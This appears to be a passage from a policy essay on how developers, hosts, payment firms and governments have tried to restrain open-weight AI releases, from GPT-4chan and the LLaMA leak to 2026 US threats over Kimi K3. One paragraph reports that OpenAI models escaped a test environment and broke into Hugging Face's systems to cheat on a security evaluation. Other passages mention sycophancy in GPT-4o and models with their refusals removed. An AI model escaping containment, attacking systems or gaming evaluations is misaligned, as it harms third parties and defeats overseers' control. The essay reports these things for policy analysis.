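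Developers influence one another's decisions about releases. A shared norm can make them hold back together, as Shlegeris hoped, but when one developer withholds a model, the next can get more credit for releasing one, as happened with the projects that set out to recreate closed models. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a further problem, the unilateralist's curse. If several well-meaning people each estimate whether a release would do more good than harm, and any of them can act alone, the person who most overestimates the good decides for everyone. They propose that each person treat the others' restraint as evidence against publishing. The Brown students instead took other people's ability to publish as a reason to go first.

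Persuasion also changes who eventually publishes if it mostly stops careful developers. Suppose ten of twenty capable developers would add warnings and take a file down on request. If persuasion stops nine of those ten and only one of the others, just one of the ten remaining potential publishers is careful. When a release is bound to happen, it might be better for a careful developer to make it. But delay has some value too, and OpenAI used its nine months to study how people might detect machine-written text.

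When the Provisional Irish Republican Army declared a ceasefire in 1997, members who rejected it formed the Real IRA, which killed 29 people with a car bomb in Omagh the following year. The ceasefire was still a success, because a small splinter group can plant far fewer bombs than the organization it left. Pressure that stops most AI developers from releasing a model can achieve much less, because a single remaining developer can supply it to everyone who wants it.

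Persuading individuals is therefore most promising where few others could take their place, as at the top of the open-weight rankings. In 2019, persuading Google might have worked better than persuading the developers. Leahy and the Brown students both relied on Google for computing power, and Leahy wrote that when he ran short he told Google's team, who usually gave him what he asked for. If Google had thought that copying GPT-2 was wrong, it could have stopped both projects by refusing to supply them.

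Leahy later helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that in 2021 published GPT-J, a model with about four times as many weights as GPT-2. The following year, someone used GPT-J for a release that divided the field more bitterly.

### GPT-4chan

On June 3, 2022, Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about what he called the worst AI ever. The Algorithmic Bridge reported that he had fine-tuned GPT-J on about three and a half years of posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racist and antisemitic abuse. He then had bots running the model post more than 30,000 messages on the same board in a few days, without disclosing that they were automated. He also put the model on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

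Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, objected publicly the same day. Kilcher replied by asking for one concrete harm that people could not already cause with GPT-2 or GPT-J. The Brown students had made the same argument, but it was weaker here because Kilcher's model produced hate speech without any further work. The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, pointed out that he could have sent the weights to researchers who asked, as he had offered to do with his records of the bots' conversations.

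Hugging Face changed its position twice. In KCramer's *Decision to Post*, a discussion thread on the model's page, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the bot experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but defended keeping the file. He wrote that the page carried clear warnings, that the company had switched off the tool for trying the model in a browser, and that researchers might learn something from the model. Other users replied that it was unreasonable to leave the model up while the company built a better system. Hugging Face then rushed out "gating", which requires people to accept conditions before downloading a model. According to Fortune (2022), the gate was in place on June 7, after more than 1,000 downloads. Soon afterwards the company disabled access completely. The Gradient reports that people had downloaded the model over 1,400 times by then.

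Copies of the model remained available. When a user complained that he could no longer load it, another replied with a link to the weights on the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, and later said he had copied them because he thought the model should be allowed.

Hugging Face had missed an easier opportunity to intervene. Kilcher had contacted the company before the release, and one of its employees, Lewis Tunstall, later wrote that it probably should have asked him to wait until the gate was ready. He might have refused, but asking for a delay of a few days would have taken little effort, and the request would have come before 1,400 people had a copy.

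The profession responded formally on June 21, when Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University published a statement condemning Kilcher. By July 5 it had 360 signatures, including those of the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, a managing director of Meta's AI laboratory and OpenAI's head of policy research. The statement came too late to influence the hosting decision. It was also narrow, condemning the use of the model to deceive people on a forum. The signatories accepted that someone might have a good reason to train a model on toxic speech, and admitted that the field lacked shared norms about releases.

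Public criticism seems to have done Kilcher little harm, and less than it did his critic Oakden-Rayner. His video soon had 143,000 views, which made it his fifth most popular, and users of Reddit's machine-learning forum mostly sided with him. His Hugging Face profile still lists the disabled model and his membership of OpenAssistant, a later volunteer project to build an open chatbot. Oakden-Rayner received a stream of transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned.

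### The LLaMA leak

On February 24, 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA models only to approved researchers who agreed to a noncommercial licence. A week later, somebody posted a link to the whole set on 4chan. Users quickly put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an account by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Meta had a return address problem, since it could not easily identify the leaker and could not track down everyone with a copy, so it went after the hosts. American copyright law protects a site from liability for its users' uploads if it promptly removes material when a rights holder complains. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), sent to GitHub on March 20, named one repository, llama-dl, whose main content was a script for downloading the weights. The agent who wrote it for Meta had reviewed what the notice describes as a representative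 number of copies of that repository, and alleged that all or most of them infringed. GitHub removed the whole network of 403 repositories.

Removing Meta's model from hosting sites was quick and took little effort, but it had little effect on supply because people can share files over BitTorrent without a host. In June 2023, two American senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the model was available "to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight", according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023).

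A private company polices a release for as long as doing so suits its business. A state that counted on Meta to contain LLaMA in March 2023 would have lost its partner by July, when Meta published Llama 2 for almost anyone to download. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) describes Meta as having gone "all-in" on such releases by October 2024. In September 2026 Meta published a model with 30 billion weights under Apache 2.0, a licence with few restrictions, as Willison (2026) noted with approval.

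Companies can't always take back a model they release by mistake. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people downloaded it in those hours and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. As far as anyone knows, they did this because they liked the model, not to defy Microsoft.

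### Civitai and the card processors

Civitai is an American site where people share image models, including small add-on files that teach a model a style, a character or a particular person's face. In 2025 Will Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022. Almost all of the models (96%) depicted women, and many users made pornography with the models.

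Civitai carried on with other suppliers after OctoML, a cloud company that ran its image generator, dropped it in December 2023 amid bad publicity. Payment firms were harder to replace. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard set rules for payment processors and can expel those that sign up sites that break the rules. Since 2021 Mastercard has required sellers of adult material to document the consent of the people shown in it, which a site can't do if it lets strangers upload models of an actress's face.

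In April 2025 Civitai tightened its rules on sexual content to satisfy its payment partners. Its card processor left anyway in May, because the site still allowed explicit AI images. A few days later Civitai banned all models of real people, even those not used for pornography, explaining that specialist payment firms required this before they would consider taking it on. Like Defense Distributed, the company gave up only what the threat covered. It kept its explicit material about fictional characters and turned to cryptocurrency and other ways of being paid.

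Volunteers started archiving the banned models as soon as they heard about the ban, and by July reporters had found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. That is about one in seven of the Oxford count, but the fraction is only a rough guide because the two counts cover different things and other copies may exist elsewhere. The ban probably still made many of these models harder to find, and it stopped people from uploading new ones to the site where most users looked. Someone who wants fake pictures of a classmate needs a new model of that classmate, so losing a convenient place to share and commission models matters more here than with LLaMA, where everyone could use the same file.

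### Hosting sites in 2026

Hugging Face has much more influence over open models than it had in 2022. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, puts Chinese models at 41% of downloads from the site, so a threat against the company could affect the distribution of models whose makers are beyond the reach of American or European courts. Those makers could use other sites instead, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Hugging Face's position may also change now that Nvidia has moved to buy it, because Nvidia has other business that a government could threaten.

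So far Hugging Face has removed little. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in November that the company had taken down one model marketed for cyberattacks and left many similar ones in place. In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their refusals removed. These models came from so many uploaders that only the host could affect them all with a single decision.

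Image tools are no better controlled. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) says that a European watchdog tested nine of the leading image tools on the site, and seven would undress a woman when plainly asked. Very few people defend that use, so Hugging Face could act against it without offending most of its users.

A legal notice can remove a developer's files but also give the developer a reason to find other ways to distribute them, which could make later removal harder. In 2026 Meta sent a legal notice to the Heretic project, which makes software for removing refusals from language models, about its modified Llama models. The project deleted them from every account it controlled, according to AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*. It then opened a mirror of its work on Codeberg, a German code-hosting site, and began looking for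 ways to distribute models without relying on any provider.

| Case | Who applied pressure | What changed | What remained available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leahy's GPT-2 copy, June 2019 | Researchers at MIRI and OpenAI | He kept it private | A better copy by two other students from August |
| GPT-4chan, June 2022 | AI researchers and users of Hugging Face | The site gated the model, then disabled it | Weights on the Internet Archive |
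| LLaMA, March 2023 | Meta | GitHub removed 403 repositories | Copies over BitTorrent |
| WizardLM 2, April 2024 | Microsoft, on its own release | Deleted within hours | Copies on GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Models of real people, May 2025 | Payment firms | Civitai banned them | Over 5,000 on Hugging Face by July |
| Heretic's Llama models, 2026 | Meta | The project deleted them | The software, with a second host |

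### Financiers and clerics

The post-2001 advice to press terrorists' financiers is easier to apply to open developers. The advice to enlist religious authorities against terrorists also looks easier to adapt to open developers, but may not be.

Terrorist financiers may be private donors, charities or smugglers, and a state has to find them before it can threaten them. The intermediaries that open AI developers rely on are registered companies with legal departments, and a handful of them handle most of the traffic. GitHub acted on Meta's notice within about a day, and Civitai rewrote its rules within a week of losing its card processor.

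Payment firms have no stake in whether people share image models, so a small risk to their main business is enough to make them withdraw. Hugging Face was founded on sharing and has defended it, so it resembles a sponsor who sympathizes with the cause and gives way only on cases it finds embarrassing. A state would get the quickest results by pressuring the least interested firms, but those firms also have the least reason to distinguish harmful models from harmless ones.

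Cutting off money has limits in both fields. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks estimated that the plot cost $400,000 to $500,000, which even a badly damaged network might raise. Uploading a modified model costs next to nothing. Financial pressure can work on Civitai, which has to pay for staff and servers, and on companies such as Moonshot, but a volunteer who gives files away has no income from them to cut off.

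Enlisting respected voices should also suit this field, since developers care about their reputations and mostly work under their own names. Leahy's case supports Wilner's view that it matters who delivers the message. Someone outside OpenAI convinced him after the company's own staff had not, and he later wrote that he had expected the world to be hostile but found people willing to talk.

But AI researchers have no agreed rule about publishing weights that such a messenger could invoke. In 2019 much of the shaming was for withholding a model. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, observed that academic language researchers reacted mostly negatively to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, and that some suspected a publicity stunt. The Gradient published an appeal for release, *OpenAI*, and then a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language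 Model*. Leahy's post asked colleagues to stop ridiculing people who delay a release. He thought the field needed to stop penalizing caution before it could consider penalizing recklessness.

The disagreement is partly about evidence. Nobel and colleagues describe the arguments that open models let outsiders everywhere search for flaws, and that a determined person can strip a model's safeguards for less than $200. Someone who gives more weight to the first argument will see a published model as a public service, and a letter signed by colleagues who favor the second won't make them ashamed of it.

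### The complaint about due process

Many open developers object to private pressure even when they dislike the model it targets. A hosting site or payment firm can act on a complaint without the proof a prosecutor would need, so lawful work may disappear along with unlawful work.

Copyright notices are the best-documented example. GitHub tells users that it doesn't judge these disputes and checks little beyond whether a notice meets the formal requirements. A user can file a counter-notice, and GitHub restores the material in 10 to 14 days unless the complainant goes to court. Every owner of the 403 repositories could have filed one, and some had a respectable argument, because it is unsettled whether model weights can be copyrighted. But a hobbyist who did so would risk a lawsuit from Meta. GitHub publishes the notices it receives partly to document how they can chill speech, and cites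 research suggesting that such letters often silence people whether or not the claims have legal merit.

Nobody outside the companies can see the payment firms' rule that Civitai had to satisfy, or appeal against it. In July 2025, card firms' concerns about certain violent sexual games led Itch.io, a site for independent game makers, to hide all its adult games from search while it checked them. Many of the hidden games were lawful and unrelated to those concerns.

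Peer pressure can also be unfair. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* objected that a letter against one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". Several signatories worked for large companies whose own models had produced offensive text, though they could fairly answer that those companies hadn't used bots to post it under false pretenses.

Defenders of private pressure usually call it mild because nobody goes to prison, companies may choose their customers, and a developer who loses one host can find another. *Codeberg Divides* (Ronacher, 2026) accepts that a site may set its own rules but argues that code hosts should be predictable and reasonably neutral. Ronacher was writing after Codeberg, the site Heretic had turned to, voted to exclude projects written largely by AI. His argument matters here because a developer can move only if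 another host will accept him. The fewer hosts and payment firms there are, the better pressure through them works and the more a mistaken decision harms the developer.

American law limits how far a state can use these firms' power to avoid the courts that protected Bernstein's successors and freed Tornado Cash from sanctions. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group claimed that New York's financial regulator had pushed insurers and banks to drop it because of its views. The Supreme Court unanimously let the claim go ahead, holding that officials may not coerce private firms into punishing speech on the government's behalf. An official can still try to persuade Hugging Face or Visa, but if she hints at an investigation, a developer whose work counts as speech may have a case against her.

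## Government threats against an activity that many people support

Officials cannot legally coerce Hugging Face in private to silence a developer, but they can openly threaten developers with a bill, an export order or sanctions. Few of a state's citizens lose anything they use when it bombs a terrorist training camp, but its companies, programmers and government offices may lose a tool they rely on when it cuts off a popular AI developer. Trager and Zagorcheva's condition that the state be better off carrying out a threat than dropping it gets harder to meet as more people at home depend on the target's work.

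### California's SB 1047

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, proposed SB 1047, which would have regulated AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut their models down, and not release any that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules. Probably no model then on the market was large enough to fall under the bill.

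Open developers objected that a company can shut down a model on its own servers but not copies on other people's computers. Wiener accepted this and limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls. He did less to address their complaint about liability. A developer still had to take reasonable care against disasters caused by modified versions of its model, unless somebody else had spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning. Hardly anyone who removes a model's refusals spends that much, so Meta might have been liable for a disaster caused by a version that a stranger had modified in an afternoon. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared this to blaming the maker of an electric motor when somebody puts the motor in a bomb. Supporters, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thought reasonable care was a modest requirement for companies spending $100 million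 on a single model.

The bill passed both houses by wide margins. Polls commissioned by its supporters found most voters in favor, while one by the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found more against than for. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly that a rule based on size would miss smaller models doing risky jobs, but he also noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Several of them had lobbied against the bill. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which mostly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Open developers learned from the veto that they could defeat a threat by lobbying the governor, which terrorist groups can't do.

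### The June order against Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American company that keeps its weights private, to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*). Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order came without warning in a secret letter. Harvard Law Review notes that it raised the unsettled question of whether a company exports anything when it answers a prompt from abroad.

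The order took effect quickly because the government could coerce Anthropic, which had an address and controlled every copy of the models. A company that publishes its weights does not have that control.

Even so, the order did a lot of damage at home. The licence requirement also applied to foreigners inside the United States (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Graylin and Rosenwasser estimate that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, so the order could have locked many of Anthropic's engineers out of their own product. Officials had reversed the ban on Fable 5 by July 1.

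On June 13, the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights and advertised it as a model that any business in any country could run on its own machines. Soon afterwards, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana AI promoted one as free of "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say that all three were responses to the order, but they offer no evidence. Z.ai can't have trained its model overnight, so the order influenced at most the timing and advertising of that release.

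Graylin and Rosenwasser are more convincing about customers. A foreign business that saw two American models become unavailable in one evening has a good reason to prefer open weights, mainly because nobody can switch them off, which is also what makes them hard to police. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have come before June, so price and quality probably explain more of it than fear of Washington does.

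### Threats over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and promised to publish the weights on July 27. Between those dates, American officials made a series of threats. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of American models, which means training its own model on their outputs. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". A White House official also alleged that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, which Nvidia's chief executive disputed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* (Schwartz) reports that the Commerce Department was formally investigating Chinese companies' access to such chips, but that an official said talks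 about adding Moonshot to the Entity List were preliminary.

The Entity List names foreign organizations to which nobody may send controlled American goods or technology without a licence, which officials usually refuse. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) describes a listing as an effective ban on American companies using a laboratory's models without permission. That is probably too strong, because someone who downloads a public file sends nothing to its author. Treasury sanctions like those on Tornado Cash would go further. According to Lawfare, the administration was reportedly considering an executive order that would also go further, by making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The order would have threatened Hugging Face and the cloud providers, which American courts can reach, rather than a company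 in Beijing.

Moonshot published the weights on July 27 as planned, but nobody seems to have told it that withholding them would end the matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a blacklisting would cost the company ten times what it gains from publishing K3. If it expects a 40% chance of blacklisting if it publishes and none if it doesn't, the expected loss from publishing is 0.4 × 10 = 4 times the gain, so it withholds the weights. But Kratsios accused Moonshot of things it had supposedly already done, so the company may have expected that it could be blacklisted either way. If it expects a 35% chance of blacklisting even when it withholds the weights, publishing adds only five percentage points of risk. The added expected loss is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 times the gain, so it publishes. Qaddafi faced the same problem in Goldman's example. The K3 dispute is therefore poor evidence about whether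 a state could deter a company from publishing by threatening to punish publication itself.

### The industry letter and Anthropic's answer

While officials were threatening Moonshot, much of the American technology industry publicly opposed restrictions. The signatories of Microsoft's July 24 letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), eventually included Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the defense contractor Palantir. The letter argues that open weights lower costs, avoid locking customers in to one supplier, and give defenders against cyberattacks tools as good as the attackers'. It acknowledges that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but it asks for protections tied to demonstrated harms. It also calls distillation a normal technique and asks for narrow remedies where companies use it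 unlawfully.

Many signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia sells chips to the people who run them, cloud companies rent out the servers, and start-ups save money by building on free weights. The profit motive explains less well why Google and OpenAI signed, since their main products are closed. Google and OpenAI may also have goals that their signatures don't reflect. Uren cites an anonymous source close to the administration who told Axios that every few months, leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models.

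Hugging Face had a more practical reason to sign. Earlier in July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into its systems to cheat on a security evaluation. When the company tried to analyze the attack with leading closed models, their safeguards interfered because the material looked like an attacker's. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. A ban would have denied an American company this help in recovering from an attack, giving it a legitimate grievance.

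Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on July 27 that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He asked instead for controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also rejected the assumption that open models will help defenders as much as attackers. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defense takes years.

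The two sides are closer than Anthropic's missing signature suggests, since the letter also endorses testing and Amodei also opposes a blanket ban. The hard case is an open model that fails its test. A company can keep a failed closed model on its own servers and add restrictions, but the only sure remedy for an open model is not to publish it, so a binding test would amount to a ban on some open releases. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from such a ban, but Google and OpenAI would gain too and still signed the letter.

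### What Washington had done by December 2026

The American government had taken several measures against Chinese AI by December, but none of them stopped anyone from publishing or downloading open weights.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Licence requirement for foreigners using two Anthropic models | None, since both were closed |
| Late July, made public October 19 | Order to remove DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies | Covers the government's own systems only |
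| October 19 | Sanctions on five Chinese companies and funds | None, since they concerned stolen Google secrets |
| November 16 | Rule on renting advanced American chips through data centers abroad | May make training harder, but does not restrict publishing |

The order banning DeepSeek from federal agencies also covers other firms' products built on its models. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* reports that it came during the K3 dispute. The order does not apply to private computers or personal use (Udinmwen, 2026, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*). A government can believably promise to stop using something itself. DeepSeek loses some customers as a result, but other Americans can still download its models.

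The October sanctions are the only ones on the list that targeted an investor. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that one target was the business of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted by an American jury of stealing trade secrets. Other targets were linked to MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture firm that had given the business its first funding. The US government could use the same method against an open developer's backers, much as it has pursued terrorist financiers. So far it has used the method in response to theft, which is much easier to condemn than publishing.

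The government had not acted on its Entity List threat by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). The press releases in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) announce no such listing through mid-November. A government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list in 2025, but The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* reports that the administration held back because it was wary of raising tensions with China. American companies' dependence on open models may also have mattered, but the restraint began long before the industry letter, and the proposed DeepSeek listing was grouped with those of chipmakers and other companies. Nobody outside the government can tell how much of the restraint was due to concerns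 about open weights.

Moonshot had little reason to be afraid. On November 4, just over three months after the threats, it published the weights of K3.1 Pro, a stronger model that it had trained without material on cyberattacks.

### Beijing as the power behind the developers

Counterterrorism strategists advise states to press a group's sponsor when they can't reach the group, as the United States did with Iran over Hezbollah. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are registered companies with offices and investors, and the Chinese government has more power over them than Iran has over Hezbollah. China requires AI services offered to the public to pass a security assessment and register before launch, and Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 registered models by the end of 2025. They add that Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying an Nvidia chip better than the domestic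 ones, to steer demand toward Chinese suppliers. A government that can tell companies which chips to avoid could surely tell them which weights to keep private. The registration rules don't do this by themselves, because they cover services offered inside China and not files on foreign hosting sites.

The comparison with Iran is weaker on motives. Iran arms Hezbollah for its own purposes, while Beijing mostly regulates these companies and benefits when foreigners adopt their products. It has described AI as a global public good, and publishing weights fits that position. The companies want foreign users too. A director at Z.ai, whom Uren quotes, said in 2025 that being open was necessary "right now" for people to use its models, which allows for a later change of policy.

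Beijing has publicly protested every American threat. Its commerce ministry first denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, translated by CSET). After the DeepSeek order, the ministry promised "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies, but also asked Washington to use the two governments' AI dialogue (*China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, Beijing Review, 2026). Officials and state-backed media portray the scrutiny of K3 as part of an American effort to contain China (*Kimi K3 under fire, part 2*, Li, 2026). If Beijing restricted open releases now, it would seem to be giving in, which is the usual difficulty with compellence. It could also retaliate, since China refines about 90% of the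 world's rare earths, which other countries' electronics industries need.

Beijing may still act for its own reasons. The Financial Times reported that Chinese regulators were talking to large technology companies about tighter export controls on AI, possibly including transfers of model weights abroad. The Sinica Podcast's hosts called this a huge deal, because these models had spread abroad through downloads open to anyone. In July, Uren expected that Beijing would soon stop tolerating powerful models with removable safeguards, and that frequent releases of highly capable open weights were coming to an end. Five months later, those releases had not ended, as K3.1 Pro shows. The Financial Times report is still the best evidence that Beijing sees some drawbacks to open release.

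The United States and China may have room for a deal. Neither government wants a stranger to have a model that can break into its power grid, and each could restrain its own companies if the other did the same. Companies would also have less reason to fear losing customers to foreign rivals if those rivals were bound by the same rule. American threats may make such a deal harder to reach by tying it to chips, copying and trade. A state that wants Beijing to limit dangerous releases would do better to ask for that alone.

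### Exemptions as offers

Deterrence needs an offer as well as a threat, and several laws treat open or small developers more leniently than others. The European Union's AI Act excuses developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free and open licence from some paperwork, mainly technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Marin's current run, at about 2.6 × 10²⁴, is about a quarter of that. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks, test their models against attack and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them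 up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, uses the same revenue threshold. University laboratories and young start-ups are well below it.

For an exemption to deter, a developer would have to value it and expect to lose it by behaving badly. These exemptions meet neither condition well. The European one saves a small team some documentation, which is hardly worth giving up a release for. It also depends on the model's licence and size, so a developer who publishes a small model with its refusals removed keeps it. A company loses its revenue exemption when its revenue grows too large. The nearest thing to a conditional offer is the Commission's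 power to declare that a smaller model poses systemic risk because of its capabilities. That power would give a developer just below the threshold some reason to avoid publishing a model that is unusually good at, say, hacking.

Legislators wrote these exemptions to spare small developers expense, so judging them only as deterrents would be unfair. One American exemption, however, favoured open release over private sharing. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule requiring an export licence for the weights of some very large models, but not for "published" weights. *The open weight paradox*, an essay on an online forum, argues that this and two other provisions made the rule largely symbolic. A company would have needed permission to send its weights to one trusted partner abroad, but not to give them to the whole world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025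 that it would rescind the rule.

Yearly grants that a state can decline to renew would be a better offer. They could provide things the industry letter asks for, including computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools. The signatories want these without conditions, but a government could reserve them for developers who test their models before publishing and hold back the ones that fail, which is roughly the testing that Amodei wants. Ai2 or a university would then have a good deal to lose, but Moonshot would not unless Beijing made it a similar offer.

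### The case for and against a ban

People who want to ban dangerous open models argue that a government has to act before release, since nobody can recall a file. They also argue that a ban can be enforced. Most downloads go through a few hosting sites, which obey legal notices within days. The largest models don't fit on a home computer, so most people who run them must rent servers from companies that a state can find. Losing a large market would also weaken a company's commercial reason for publishing a model.

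Opponents reply that these measures would burden only people who obey the law. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), a commentary in ChinaTechNews, argues that a ban in the United States would not stop programmers elsewhere from using Chinese models or keep attackers from getting them. Just Security similarly argues that export controls can delay an adversary but are unlikely to work once developers on every continent share and adapt the models. Uren worries about misuse but opposes an outright ban on foreign open weights because American companies have good reasons to use them. A ban on American developers would also raise the unsettled question of whether weights are speech.

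Both sides could be right about who would obey. Suppose 100,000 people in a country use a model lawfully and 100 use it for crime, and a ban stops 95% of the first group but only 40% of the second. The ban takes the model away from 95,000 lawful users to stop 40 criminals. If those 40 would have written fraudulent emails, which they can still do with an older model, the ban isn't justified. If one of them would have started an epidemic, it probably is, although the other 60 criminals could still use the model. Whether a ban is justified therefore depends heavily on what the model can do, which a government can't determine from where the company is registered.

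The US government's measures have mostly distinguished AI models by country of origin. The DeepSeek order would not cover Ergo, even though a hobbyist might also be able to remove Ergo's safeguards. A rule based on dangerous capability would have to cover both K3.1 Pro and Ergo, whose developer, Amazon, signed the letter.

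## Released model weights that cannot be recalled

If a government proved that K3.1 Pro or Ergo was dangerous, Moonshot or Amazon could take its files down, but neither company could recover other people's copies. A threat against a developer therefore has to work before the developer publishes the weights. Most technical protection also has to be in place by then, because people will keep using the published version.

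### Withdrawn models that stayed in use

In October 2022 the American company Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, on Hugging Face, where it became one of the most popular models. Runway deleted it in late August 2024 without a public explanation. One possible reason is that the model's training images came from LAION-5B, a huge collection of links to web images, in which Stanford researchers had found links to child sexual abuse images. Software that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working, so users put up another copy, and most programmers only had to change an address in their code. The copy's maintainers call it a mirror of the deleted original and disclaim any connection with Runway.

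In the autumn of 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google that Gemma, its family of open-weight models, had invented a sexual misconduct accusation against her. She told the company to shut the models down until it could control them. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try it, but left the weights available to download. Deleting them would have achieved little, because Google had announced that May that Gemma models had passed 150 million downloads and that people had published more than 70,000 variants.

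*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that OpenAI has released both closed and open-weight models. In April 2025 the company discovered that an update had made its closed model GPT-4o flatter people excessively, and it restored the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which soon had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If that model had a similar fault, OpenAI could publish a better one, but it could not make anyone switch.

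To recall a model, a government would also have to find the models that other people had built from it. DeepSeek published R1 on January 20, 2025. A week later, Hugging Face's chief executive counted more than 500 models derived from it, with 2.5 million downloads in total, five times as many as the original. If DeepSeek had deleted R1 that week, it would have removed the model behind only about one in six of the combined downloads.

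These models were all popular, so somebody was bound to save them. If the owner of an obscure model deletes it after a few days, it may well be gone for good. But a model that gave criminals an unusual ability would probably not stay obscure for long. People also kept PGP, the Liberator gun files and the leaked LLaMA weights in circulation against the wishes of governments or owners.

### Keeping a copy and running it

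Developers usually store each model weight in two bytes, and heavy compression reduces that to half a byte. After compression, even K3.1 Pro fits on a portable drive. The table assumes a connection of one gigabit per second, which many offices and some homes have.

| Model | Weights | Size | Time to download | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | About 1 billion | About 4 gigabytes | Half a minute | A consumer graphics card |
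| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | About 60 gigabytes, already compressed | 8 minutes | One data-center chip with 80 gigabytes of memory |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 terabytes compressed | 3 hours | A server with eight chips of 288 gigabytes each |

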